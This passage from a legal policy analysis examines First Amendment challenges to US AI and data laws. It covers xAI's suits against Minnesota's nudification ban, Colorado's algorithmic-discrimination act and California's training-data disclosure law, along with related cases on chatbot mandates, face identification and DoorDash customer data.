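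xAI appealed to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Minnesota. Frank declined to suspend the law in the meantime (Miller (2026), in *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*, covers that order), but on 2 October the appeals court did so. Its order was one sentence long and gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Judges normally consider a challenger's chances of winning before they grant such an order, so xAI's arguments probably made some impression. Nobody outside the court can tell which of them did. xAI had asked Frank to stop the state from enforcing the law against xAI, so other companies should be slow to assume that the order protects them.

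### Who speaks when Grok undresses a photo?

Minnesota's brief argues that xAI has no speech of its own at stake, quoting the company's complaint, which describes Grok Imagine's output as "images and videos that users create". If the users are the speakers, the state says, xAI cannot rely on their rights because its interests conflict with theirs, since it forbids them to make these pictures and has sued some who did. Together, these arguments would leave no one in the case with a free speech right to assert.

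That argument is probably too simple. xAI's interests conflict with those of a user who wants a fake nude of a classmate, but they match those of users who want lawful pictures that the ban also covers, and those are the users whose rights matter in the case. In *Garcia*, Conway let Character Technologies raise its users' rights, although Minnesota cites the case for a different point, that a chatbot app can be a product.

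The state also argues that the law is content-neutral because it regulates a tool's function, as a ban on software that breaks copy protection does. This is its weakest argument, because deciding whether the law covers a picture requires looking at whose body it shows and which parts of it. A judge who applied the ordinary test would probably call the law content-based.

Minnesota could still win under strict scrutiny. The state's Supreme Court applied that standard in 2020 when it upheld a ban on sharing real private sexual images without consent. The interest here is at least as strong, and the state says in its brief that xAI concedes it is compelling. Frank's order cites an estimate, based on a sample, that one AI image tool, which the attorney general's office identifies as Grok, produced about 3 million photorealistic sexualised images in its first 11 days, including some 23,000 of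 children. xAI itself says it has made over 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

xAI's best examples of lawful pictures are political. According to News From The States, it points to an AI-generated image, posted by President Trump, of himself and several officials in swimwear in the Lincoln Memorial Reflecting Pool. The company says that the men's bare chests could count as intimate parts. The state replies that the ban excludes satire, because it covers only pictures that a reasonable person would take as real, and that anyone may still make such a picture with software that demands skill. The first reply leaves out satire that looks convincing. The second would be a poor answer if a state told cartoonists which pens they could use.

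*Moody* makes these examples less useful than they look. The Supreme Court sent the cases back because both appeals courts had concentrated on the main feeds of services like Facebook and had not considered everything else the laws covered. On a facial challenge, xAI would have to show that pictures like the one in the reflecting pool substantially outweigh the child abuse images and other material that the state may ban. Minnesota points out in its brief that the company offers a few examples and no figures.

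### Liability without fault

xAI also objects that the law imposes strict liability, meaning liability without fault. A company can forbid nudification, block nearly all of it and ban the users who try, and still owe up to $500,000 for one picture that gets through. This objection does not depend on whether a fake nude deserves protection, as a case about a Los Angeles bookshop shows.

In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance under which Eleazer Smith had been convicted of having an obscene book in his shop, because it did not require him to know what was in the book. Obscenity is unprotected, so the city could have punished a seller who knew. But the Court reasoned that a seller liable for every book in his shop will stock only those he has inspected, and the public will lose lawful books along with obscene ones. Barthold cites *Smith* for the reader's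 right to receive information, but it is also one of the Court's main decisions on fault, and the later rules for publishers build on it.

Deciding whether an AI system's output is protected speech therefore doesn't settle whether a law imposing liability for it is constitutional. A court could hold that fake nude pictures are unprotected and still strike down Minnesota's liability rule, because a developer afraid of the penalty would also block swimwear, medical pictures and political jokes. It could also hold that a model's output is fully protected and still uphold a narrow law against companies that knowingly supply a tool for making fake nude pictures of people.

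*Smith* also weakens the state's use of *Moody*. Minnesota lists child abuse images and obscenity as cases in which its law is plainly valid. But the Court in *Smith* also treated the book as unprotected, so the list does not answer the objection about fault, which applies to every picture that a careful company fails to block.

The state responds in its brief that xAI knows how to find and count illegal uses of its tool and cannot play "the proverbial ostrich". This is an argument that xAI was at fault. A law that required recklessness would cover a company that behaved as the state describes, so the argument does not justify penalising a company that took every reasonable precaution.

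Minnesota has better replies. Smith did not write the books he sold, whereas xAI's own system makes the picture. The state says that xAI admits it can switch off only the nudification feature, so the law should suppress fewer lawful pictures than a cautious bookseller would suppress lawful books. *Smith* was also a criminal case, and Minnesota's penalties are civil, although that difference may not comfort a small developer facing $500,000 a picture. *Garcia* also suggests that an AI system can be a product, and American law has long held makers liable without fault for defective products. The more a court treats the system as a product rather than as speech, the more normal strict liability looks. But a plaintiff in a product case must still prove a defect. A tool that blocks nearly every attempt may have no defect, and Minnesota's law doesn't require one.

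Kosseff (2026) suggests in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment* that the appeal may settle what state of mind AI companies must have before a state can hold them liable. But Frank ruled on delay and irreparable harm, and the Eighth Circuit could decide the appeal on those grounds alone, without reaching that question.

A state that copied Minnesota's rule for inferences would have a weaker case even if Minnesota won. A second program can check a finished picture for nudity with fair accuracy. But advice can imply an inference about health without stating it, such as a suggestion to phone the neighbour before visiting because treatment days are tiring. To be sure of avoiding penalties, a developer would have to block much ordinary conversation about other people. The woman who wants to bring her neighbour a meal also has a better claim to her answer than a user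 has to a fake nude, because the answer may be true and she wants to use it to help.

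## Laws on what a model must say or refuse: xAI v. Colorado

Minnesota's nudification law bans a specific kind of picture. Colorado's 2024 law was less direct. It required AI developers to guard against discriminatory decisions by the people who use their systems, and left the developers to work out what the systems should stop saying. xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026, more than three months before it sued Minnesota. It argued that requiring a language model's developer to guard against certain outcomes amounts to regulating what the model says. If courts accept that argument, many safety laws that never mention speech will have to pass free speech tests.

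### Colorado's duty of care

Senate Bill 24-205 applied to "high-risk" AI systems, those that make or substantially influence a "consequential decision" about someone's job, schooling, loan, housing, insurance, healthcare, or access to legal or government services. Developers and the businesses that used their systems had to take reasonable care to protect people from foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination". The act defined this as unlawful treatment or impact that disfavours people because of traits such as age, race or disability. Including "impact" extended the duty to systems that harm one group more than another without anyone intending it.

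Suppose a warehouse firm asks Grok to rank 300 applicants, and the ranking puts women near the bottom because the model associates heavy work with men. Colorado's act, which never took effect, would have required the firm to assess the system's effects and tell applicants that AI was involved. xAI would have had to take care to prevent such a result, give its customers documentation about bias, and publish a summary of how it managed the risk. If xAI discovered that Grok had caused discrimination, or probably had, it would have had 90 days to tell the attorney general, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues Colorado to block AI bias law claiming First Amendment violations* (2026). Each violation could have cost $20,000.

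The definition exempted systems whose only purpose was to widen a pool of applicants or customers to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations, and Attorney General Phil Weiser, who alone could enforce it, called it "really problematic". The legislature postponed the act's start to 30 June 2026 without changing its requirements.

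### Why xAI calls the act a speech law

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes how a developer's judgments get into a model. Staff choose the training data, write example answers, decide which replies to reward, and add instructions and filters. The complaint suggests that a developer from Oklahoma City who dislikes the Denver Nuggets could train a model to name the wrong man as the best basketball player. xAI says that it designs Grok to seek the truth without regard to political correctness, and that every such design choice is protected expression. It says that preventing discriminatory impact would require it to retrain or constrain Grok, which would change the answers.

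xAI argues that the act is content-based because its duty applies to answers about job applicants and borrowers but not to answers about protein folding. It calls the diversity exception viewpoint discrimination, since Colorado objects to some unequal results and welcomes others. It also relies on its users' right to receive Grok's unaltered answers, citing *Lamont*. If a court agreed, it would apply strict scrutiny, and xAI says existing civil rights laws already offer a less restrictive way to fight discrimination.

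xAI's strongest argument is its objection to the diversity exception. Vermont lost *Sorrell* largely because it let its own side use data that it kept from drug marketers, and xAI could point to a similar contrast in Colorado's exception. But a court could have struck out the exception and kept the rest of the law.

The broader claim about content is weaker. A ranking of applicants is part of a hiring decision, and the law already forbids employers to reject people because of their sex. Colorado could have argued that its act only made the supplier of the ranking share responsibility for decisions that were already unlawful. xAI answers that the act reached much further, because it covered any content that someone used as a basis for a decision. It says the act would cover a judge's spreadsheet of applicants' grades, although making one carries no risk of bias. The company also cannot tell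 which conversations will end up in a hiring file, so it would have to change Grok for everyone.

That last point is a real difficulty with putting duties on general-purpose models, but xAI overstates it by claiming that every way of complying requires changing the model's data, architecture or training. xAI could also comply by forbidding customers to rank applicants with Grok, or by selling a separate hiring tool and testing that.

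xAI's two lawsuits also fit together awkwardly. In Minnesota it described Grok's pictures as things that users create, while in Colorado it describes Grok's answers as the product of its own editorial judgment. The company could reconcile the two by claiming rights in the design for itself and rights in the results for its users. A judge would still want to know which human being chose a particular answer, which is the question that Barrett left open in *Moody*.

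### The Justice Department's different argument

The federal government joined the suit on xAI's side on 24 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) calls this the Trump administration's first move in court to limit states' power over AI. The Justice Department (2026) argued that the act violated the Equal Protection Clause, which bars states from treating people unequally without sufficient justification. It did not base its own claim on free speech.

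Cooper, Weaver and colleagues (2026), in *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, divide the Justice Department's equal protection claim into two parts. The department says the act compelled discrimination, because a company liable for unequal results will adjust its system by race or sex until the results look equal. It also says the act authorised discrimination through the diversity exception. The department may have chosen an equal protection theory for procedural reasons. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important, and the judge granted the department's request to join the same day.

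The argument about compelled discrimination could reach far beyond AI, because federal employment law has long allowed some claims about unintended effects. The argument also involves a conflict between laws against discrimination and laws against inferring sensitive traits. A lender that does not know its applicants' race may have to guess it to learn whether its model treats racial groups differently, and a ban on such inferences would forbid the guess. A state that wants both kinds of law needs an exemption for testing.

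### The replacement and the pause

Colorado repealed the duty of care before any judge could rule on it. Its replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which Polis signed on 14 May, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) describes the new law as mostly about notices. A developer must give its customers documentation on the system's intended uses, known risks and categories of training data. A business that lets such a system materially influence a decision must tell people so. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the decision and the system's role in it.

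That person may then correct factual errors and ask for a review, to the extent commercially reasonable, by a human with the authority to overrule the system. The law does not require a business to correct the system's opinions, predictions or scores. If a model wrongly concluded from shopping records that an applicant had diabetes, the applicant could correct the record of a purchase that somebody else made but would depend on the reviewer to disregard the conclusion. The law also excludes language systems that only provide information, so it would not cover most conversations with Grok.

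Both complaints challenge a duty that no longer exists, but the suit is still open. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* reproduces an order of 27 April that all sides wanted. The order bars Colorado from enforcing the 2024 act, or any replacement passed in the same session, over anything that happens up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for an injunction. The order does not limit this protection to xAI. xAI must request the injunction within 28 days after the state finishes its rules.

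The Colorado Department of Law (2026) proposed rules on 11 August, took comments until 26 October, and must adopt the required rules by 1 January. By mid-November xAI had filed no request, so a ruling is unlikely before 2027. Nobody will therefore be able to enforce the new act when it takes effect. xAI will probably have to rewrite its First Amendment claim as an objection to compelled disclosure, an objection it has also raised against California's law on training data.

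### "Truthful outputs"

The White House has also tried to stop laws like Colorado's by executive order. In a December 2025 order, President Trump said that Colorado's act might force models to produce false results. He directed the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require "alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models" (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*).

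The result was the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which the agency proposed in July. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) explains how the FTC applies the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Users expect a model to pursue the goals they give it, so a company that secretly steers answers towards an ideological goal may be deceiving them. The FTC adds that federal law overrides a state law like Colorado's to the extent that the two conflict. The proposal also targets Colorado's revised act, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). Comments closed on 31 July, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version.

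EPIC and EFF, which disagree about much of privacy law, both objected. EPIC (2026) replied that a company does not deceive anyone by obeying a state consumer protection law. EFF (2026), writing with Public Knowledge and Fight for the Future, argued that the FTC would become an "arbiter of which AI outputs are sufficiently accurate", which would itself violate the First Amendment. xAI makes a similar complaint about Colorado.

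A company can also easily avoid the conflict the FTC describes. The FTC's theory depends on hidden steering, and a company can comply with a state law and tell its users that it has. Colorado's new law requires more disclosure, which makes deception less likely. A policy statement only announces how an agency plans to enforce a statute, and judges decide whether federal law displaces state law.

The theory would be even weaker against a law that requires a model to refuse. A chatbot that says it will not guess at a neighbour's illness has given the user no false answer and hidden nothing. According to Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026), the FTC does not object when companies block illegal content or prevent cyberattacks, so it already accepts some refusals. A state would find it much harder to defend a law that made a model say something false, such as that a named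 man is healthy when the records show otherwise.

### What Chiles means for a chatbot

The most relevant Supreme Court decision also involved a Colorado law. *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided nine days before xAI sued, concerned a human counsellor, but legislatures will want to defend chatbot laws with the argument Colorado made, that it was regulating care and not speech.

Justice Gorsuch, writing for the Supreme Court, rejected that defence and then considered what the state let counsellors say. A counsellor could support a minor who was exploring a new gender identity, but could not help one who wanted to return to an earlier identity or lose a same-sex attraction. The Court called this viewpoint discrimination and sent the case back for the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny. According to SCOTUSblog, the justices strongly hinted that the ban would fail. Justice Jackson, the only dissenter,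 would have treated the law as an ordinary regulation of medical care.

Colorado had compared its ban to three older kinds of law, and the Court's answers to these comparisons are instructive for anyone drafting rules for chatbots:

- **Licensing.** The Court said that licensing laws traditionally test a professional's qualifications, not opinions, and that the first state bill to license counsellors dates only from 1976. Chatbots have an even shorter history, so a state will find no old tradition to rely on.
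- **Informed consent.** A state can make a surgeon describe an operation's risks because the operation would be an assault without consent. A chatbot performs no operation, so a state must defend a required warning in some other way, usually under *Zauderer*.
- **Malpractice.** A patient who sues must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury, and the Court thought this left room for speech. Lawsuits like Megan Garcia's, which have to prove harm in a particular case, therefore look safer than a statute listing forbidden replies.

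The ruling would cover a law that let a companion chatbot encourage a teenager's gender transition but not question it, or a law that did the reverse. It also creates a problem for a ban on encouraging suicide, which few people would oppose, because the ban takes a side if it doesn't also cover discouraging suicide. The state's best answer is that many states make it a crime to help someone kill himself, and that a law may restrict speech closely tied to a crime. That answer works for a chatbot that explains a method to a user who has announced a plan, but not for one that presents the case for assisted dying to a student writing an essay.

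Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, wrote separately about laws that single out a subject but take no side on it. She thought such laws raise a harder question, and that strict scrutiny may be unnecessary where there is no real risk that the government is suppressing ideas. She had doctors' and counsellors' offices in mind, but a rule against guessing at strangers' illnesses fits her description well, since it forbids every guess, whether correct or wrong, kind or cruel. Only two justices signed the opinion, so lower courts do not have to follow it.

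A chatbot also differs from Kaley Chiles because it has no views of its own to silence. A court that accepted Salib's theory could distinguish her case on that ground and apply a less strict test. Courts may soon have to decide whether to do so, because states have begun to regulate how chatbots respond to users in crisis.

### Six mandates, from testing to approval

Legislatures have proposed or passed many rules on how AI models must behave, and some regulate content much more directly than others. The table starts with rules that do not regulate what a model says. Rules requiring approval before release come last because they can hold back everything a model might say, even if the law mentions no particular subject.

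| What the law requires | Likely test | State's best argument | Developer's best argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test the model and keep a safety plan | Rational-basis review, or intermediate scrutiny | Testing is engineering, like crashing a car into a wall | A test for "bias" makes the state's idea of bias the standard |
| Say that the user is talking to an AI | *Zauderer* review | It is a plain fact about the product | Repeated notices interrupt stories and conversations |
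| Take crisis steps when a user mentions suicide | Disputed, from *Zauderer* review to strict scrutiny | A line of factual help may save a life | The state is putting its own script into a private conversation |
| Refuse to name a stranger in a photo | Intermediate or strict scrutiny, depending on the drafting | A stranger cannot see the search coming or object to it | The name is true, and the user may need it |
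| Refuse to state a guessed sensitive trait | Strict scrutiny in most courts | The guess concerns private life, and the rule takes no side | The rule depends entirely on what the answer says |
| Get government approval before release | The rules on prior restraint, if release counts as speech | Officials check for dangerous abilities, as with a new drug | An official could keep a whole model from the public |

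Testing rules become harder to defend when companies must disclose the results. Requiring a company to test a model for its ability to help with cyberattacks, and to keep the records, does not dictate what the company says, but requiring it to publish an assessment of the model's "discrimination" makes it speak on a contested subject. xAI challenged that part of the 2024 act in a separate claim.

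One statute often covers both AI notices and crisis steps. California's SB 243 requires companion chatbot operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, which must include referring them to a crisis service. Colorado passed its own Chatbot Safety Act in May 2026, also effective on 1 January 2027. According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, operators must estimate users' ages, disclose that the chatbot is an AI, and have procedures for suicide and self-harm. They must also protect teenagers from sexually explicit content and "simulated emotional dependence", and may not present a chatbot's answers as equivalent to a licensed professional's services.

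A court would probably judge these duties separately. The ban on posing as a professional is the easiest to defend, since the First Amendment does not protect misleading commercial speech. *Paxton* supports checking users' ages to keep sexual material from minors. The rule on emotional dependence is much harder to defend, because it seems to forbid a warm tone as well as a manipulative one. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's restrictions on violent video games for minors, and a developer would argue that affectionate conversation deserves at least as much protection as those games.

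Crisis steps are difficult to defend under *Zauderer* because it covers facts about a business's own service, and a suicide hotline is someone else's service. The same problem counted against California in the pregnancy clinics case. But those clinics had to advertise state programmes that included abortion, which they opposed, and a chatbot company would struggle to say that it opposes suicide prevention. A state would probably win even under strict scrutiny if its law only required the chatbot to give a phone number when a user seemed to be in crisis. Its chances would fall if the law scripted the rest of the conversation or made the chatbot stop talking, because a user who mentions suicide may want to discuss a friend's death.

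For a sensitive trait, the analysis is largely the same as for the hypothetical state ban on inference, except that this law lets the model guess the trait but forbids it to state the guess. That makes the state's case harder, because Colorado's regulators might defend a limit on what a lender's software computes as a rule about lending, but a rule about what a chatbot may tell a user looks like a rule about speech. The state's best chance is to rely on Kagan's concurrence.

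Requiring approval before release raises the oldest objection in free speech law, the objection to licensing printers. Courts presume that a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before anyone has heard it, is invalid. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed film censorship only with strict safeguards, including a quick decision and prompt review by a judge. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, proposed in late 2026, would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The government would say it is licensing a machine because of what the machine can do. That is a good argument if the law sets a deadline and lets officials consider only abilities such as breaking into computers. It would fail if an official could withhold approval because a model was too sympathetic to one party.

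### Refusing to name a stranger

Someone photographs a woman on a train and asks a chatbot who she is. The model might read the name on her conference badge. It might recognise her because its training data included many captioned pictures of her, or send the photo to a face search engine and repeat the result. It might use the school crest on her bag to find her in a team photo on a public web page. A law that requires the model to refuse must specify which of these methods it covers.

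Even without a law, a developer can make its model refuse, and xAI's complaint against Colorado describes how. The developer can train the model on examples in which it declines, reward it for declining, or put a rule in the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every query. It can also add a filter that checks each answer before the user sees it. xAI mentions filters that look for phone numbers, email addresses and home addresses, and a similar filter could look for a name given in reply to a photo of a face.

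A company that has its model refuse to name strangers does not violate the First Amendment, which binds only the government. A user who dislikes the refusal has no free speech claim against the company, but can try a competitor's model. If *Moody* covers the design of a model, the company also has a free speech right of its own, and a state could not easily order it to start naming strangers.

The same refusal raises a constitutional question when a statute requires it. The developer can no longer choose to give the name, the user cannot get it from a competitor, and an official gets to decide whether an answer came too close to revealing it. The state must also justify the rule, whereas the company could have adopted it for any reason or none.

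A refusal isn't truly voluntary if a company adds it because an attorney general threatened to investigate. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private businesses into suppressing speech on the government's behalf. EFF warns of the same kind of pressure on AI companies in its comment on the FTC's proposal. A government that publishes advice and leaves companies free to ignore it is much less likely to violate the First Amendment.

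A developer that already refuses might also have trouble challenging the law. To sue before the state enforces a statute, a company generally must intend to do something the statute arguably forbids. The plaintiff would more likely be a face search company, the maker of glasses that identify people, or a reporter. A judge would then consider mainly how the law affects that plaintiff's uses, and the state would look worse if the plaintiff were a reporter.

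The state could write the law in two ways. A **matching rule** would ban the use of an AI system to compare a stranger's face with other images without the stranger's consent. An **answer rule** would ban an AI system from telling a user the name of a stranger in a photo.

The matching rule resembles the Illinois biometric law, to which the judges in the Clearview cases applied intermediate scrutiny. The rule applies regardless of what the search finds or what the user does with the result, so the state can call it neutral, and it would probably survive. But it would not stop the model from reading the badge or following the school crest. A model that learned the woman's face in training may also produce her name without any separate comparison that an investigator could find.

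The answer rule covers all of these methods. But a judge would have to read the answer to tell whether a company broke the rule, which is the usual sign of a content-based law. The rule would probably fail in the Fourth Circuit, which applied strict scrutiny in a case about home addresses. A court that followed *Trans Union* might accept that a private passenger's name is not a matter of public concern and apply intermediate scrutiny.

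The state would argue that the woman on the train, like the passenger opposite the camera glasses, cannot see or refuse the search. It would add that her name leads to her employer and her street, and that a law punishing only stalking would help her only after the stalker had found her. The developer would answer that her name is true and often public, and that many users have good reasons to ask, such as a woman with a photo of the man who attacked her. Volunteers who identify masked immigration agents would be breaking the law too. If strict scrutiny applied, the developer would also argue that the state could have let people opt out or punished only harmful uses.

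Exempting public officials and celebrities would answer part of that objection, but a system has to identify a face before it can apply the exemption. The matching rule forbids that step, so it cannot easily contain the exemption. The answer rule can, because it lets the system identify the person before determining whether to name them. The state therefore has to choose between the matching rule, which is easier to defend in court, and the answer rule, which leaves more room for scrutiny of officials. An exemption for people visibly on duty would avoid some of the difficulty, since a model can detect a uniform without identifying the wearer, but it would not cover an agent in plain clothes.

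Either rule should also require only reasonable precautions, as a law on home addresses should. Users will try to get around the precautions by cropping the photo, or by offering a name and asking the model to confirm it. If a developer owed a penalty every time this worked, it would stop its model from discussing faces at all, including those in news photos and family albums.

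## Compelled disclosure: AI training data and delivery customers

When a ban looks hard to defend, a legislature can require disclosure instead, as Colorado did when it replaced its duty of care for AI developers. A disclosure rule doesn't restrict what a company infers about people, but the company can challenge it as compelled speech. Three lawsuits test how far a government can go in requiring disclosure. They concern AI training data, the customer records of food delivery apps, and prices set by algorithms.

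### Why the choice of test often decides the case

Suppose a city makes restaurants print calorie counts on their menus. Under *Zauderer* review, the lenient test for requiring a business to disclose plain facts about its own product, the city only has to show that the numbers could help diners choose. Under intermediate scrutiny, a restaurant could ask the city to prove that diners use the numbers and to explain why a leaflet would not be enough.

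According to Sokhansanj and Arnold's *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026), most disclosure laws survive if *Zauderer* applies. A judge must first decide whether the required statement is commercial speech, because other compelled speech gets strict scrutiny by default. If it is commercial, the judge must choose between the two milder tests, and courts disagree about how. Some apply *Zauderer* to any factual statement about a product, including country-of-origin labels on meat. A minority of judges would limit it to correcting misleading advertisements.

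What counts as "uncontroversial" has also become less clear since the Supreme Court ruled for the California pregnancy clinics in 2018. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has since rejected cancer warnings about two chemicals because scientists disagreed about the risk. So a legislature can no longer assume that courts will apply the lenient test to a factual notice.

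### What California makes AI developers publish

Since 1 January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data online. The law lists 12 topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, why the developer cleaned or altered them, and whether they contain personal information. It covers systems released since 2022, even free ones. It sets no penalty of its own, so the state would probably enforce it through its general law against unfair business practices.

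The forum writer would learn very little from a developer's answer to the question about personal information. Almost any model trained on web pages was trained on some personal information, so most developers will answer yes. The writer would not learn whether the data included their own posts, or whether the model can infer diabetes from remarks about glucose tablets. AB 2013 covers what goes into a model, so a developer can comply without examining what the model can infer about people.

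xAI sued on 29 December 2025. It claimed that the law compelled speech, took its trade secrets without payment and was too vague. OpenAI and Anthropic instead posted summaries, which were fairly general, as Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports that xAI has also published one, which names broad groups such as public internet data. If California accepts summaries like these, xAI will have difficulty showing that the law costs it any secrets.

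### Why Bernal refused an injunction

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal declined to block the law. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of the opinion. Bernal thought the summaries were probably commercial speech because they help people choose between AI models. For example, someone with a medical question may want to know whether a developer trained its model on medical data.

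xAI argued that California really wanted to root out bias and so influence what Grok says. It relied on a phrase about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases". Bernal replied that the phrase came from a labour federation that supported the bill, and that nothing in the statute regulates a model's answers.

Bernal was inclined to think that the summaries were factual and uncontroversial, but he chose intermediate scrutiny because the Supreme Court has rarely used *Zauderer* outside misleading advertising. The law survived mainly because xAI was seeking an early injunction, which required it to show that it would probably win, and Bernal found only a "distinct possibility" of that. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he objected to the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals" about its industry.

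California would lose that advantage at a trial, where it would have to justify the law. Bernal wrote that evidence might show that high-level summaries are of little use to consumers or that the state asks for more than it needs.

### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit (No. 26-1591), which heard argument on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by 28 November, as Popular AI reports. Bernal has paused his own proceedings, and the duty to publish remains in force. The appeals court is reviewing only the refusal of an injunction, but its choice of test would guide later cases.

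xAI wants strict scrutiny. It set out its reasons in March in xAI's *Brief for Amicus Curiae X.AI LLC in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which asked the Supreme Court to review a Ninth Circuit ruling on drug prices. In xAI's view, commercial speech is speech that proposes a transaction, and a company that is saying nothing proposes nothing. Intermediate scrutiny was made for restrictions on advertising, and *Zauderer* for correcting misleading advertisements, so neither suits an order to break a silence. The company calls its choice of training data its "secret sauce" and says that competitors would learn from even a partial account.

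California answers that the summaries are "classic commercial speech" because they help consumers compare products, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, supports the state, arguing for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about products and saying that xAI has not shown an undue burden (Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)). On this view, disclosure serves the First Amendment because readers gain information and the company gives up only its preference not to disclose.

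Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that also supports California, compares the summary to an ingredient label and notes that xAI's own lawyers compared training data to ingredients in their trade secret arguments. The comparison favours the state, because a list of ingredients does not reveal the recipe. The group also points out that tobacco companies did not want to print health warnings, so a company's not wanting to speak cannot determine what counts as commercial speech.

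xAI is on firmer ground when it asks where the state's power ends. If consumer interest were enough, it says, a state could make Rolex explain its prices or Goldman Sachs publish its junior bankers' hours. One of the judges, Danielle Forrest, pressed California's lawyer on the same point. A limit to facts about the product would protect Goldman Sachs, but perhaps not Rolex, because the drug-price ruling let Oregon make manufacturers explain why their medicines cost what they do.

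California's supporters also have to be careful about how they justify the disclosure, because the more important it is to public debate, the less it resembles an ingredient label. The state says the summaries help people judge where a model's biases might come from, and the Knight Institute says people need them as citizens as well as consumers.

A broad win for xAI could endanger laws that matter more than AB 2013. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* names California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require leading AI developers to publish safety plans. A lawyer for Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology told Transformer that the courts would probably favour California.

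### X Corp. v. Bonta, a disclosure law that failed

xAI compares AB 2013 to a law that the Ninth Circuit blocked in 2024. California's AB 587 made social media companies report how they moderated posts in categories that the state chose, including hate speech, racism, misinformation and radicalisation. X Corp., then another of Elon Musk's companies, challenged the reports. The trial judge had applied *Zauderer* and let the law stand. The Ninth Circuit held that the reports were not commercial speech, applied strict scrutiny and found that X would probably win. It left the trial court to decide whether the rest of the law could stand without them.

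The court distinguished a company's rules from its opinions about them. A platform's existing rules may be commercial speech, since they are terms of service, but AB 587 would also have made platforms describe their practices in the state's vocabulary, and so reveal their views on contested subjects. A state could probably make a platform publish its rule against insults, but could not make it report what it considers racist.

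Most of AB 2013 falls on the safe side of that line, because it requires facts such as the size of a dataset. The exception may be the duty to state the purpose of any data cleaning. That purpose can be controversial, contrary to the view of Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, because a developer that deletes racist posts from its training data has to decide which posts are racist, and xAI sells Grok as a model that ignores political correctness. But AB 2013 names no categories and lets developers choose the wording, so a developer could write that it removed duplicates and abusive material. If a court still objected to this duty, it could block that one topic and keep the other 11.

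The Ninth Circuit drew a roughly similar line in a climate case in November 2026. Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements* reports that the court let California require companies to publish the emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy. It temporarily blocked requirements to report indirect emissions and the financial risks of climate change, which depend much more on judgment.

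### DoorDash v. City of New York

The next case is about a disclosure that would not have included information about a product. When someone orders food through DoorDash, Grubhub or Uber Eats, the app keeps the customer's full name, phone number, email address and delivery address. The restaurant usually gets only the order and the customer's first name and last initial. The app can use its data to advertise rival restaurants to the same customer.

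In 2021 New York City passed a law to help restaurants reach their own customers. At a restaurant's request, a delivery app had to hand over the contact details and orders of everyone who had bought from that restaurant through the app, at least once a month and in a machine-readable format. The law presumed that customers consented, and those who objected had to opt out of each order separately. The three companies sued.

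On 5 August 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, ruled for the delivery apps in *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York*. Judge Richard Wesley first rejected *Zauderer* review, which covers only information about the speaker's own goods or services. The court had used it to uphold calorie counts on menus and warnings on lamps that contain mercury, but a customer's phone number is a fact about the customer. The city argued that the details describe the service because the apps sell access to customers. Wesley answered that a statement about access might give the number of customers or the expected volume of orders, but not customers' names. *Zauderer* review is also meant to help buyers choose, and a restaurant learns nothing about an app's terms from a mailing list.

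Wesley then applied intermediate scrutiny, assuming in the city's favour that the customer records were commercial speech and that helping restaurants was an important enough aim. The law still failed because the city had not shown that it needed to compel so much speech.

The law's first fault was that it presumed customers' consent. Uber Eats already shared some customers' details with restaurants if the customers opted in, and the apps had proposed the same approach to the city council. The city objected that an opt-in would produce less data. Wesley replied that any milder rule would produce less data when data is the speech being compelled. The city itself had said that a small group of loyal customers was the most valuable, so more names might not help restaurants more.

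The second fault was that customers were presumed to agree unless they opted out on every order. The city offered no evidence that this was necessary. Wesley noted that a lasting opt-out would compel less speech but did not rule on whether it would be enough.

Judge Park (2026) agreed in *DoorDash, Inc. v. City of New York* but thought the aim itself was unacceptable. Park wrote that governments have long required disclosures to prevent deception or protect health, but that New York City was taking valuable data from one industry to favour another.

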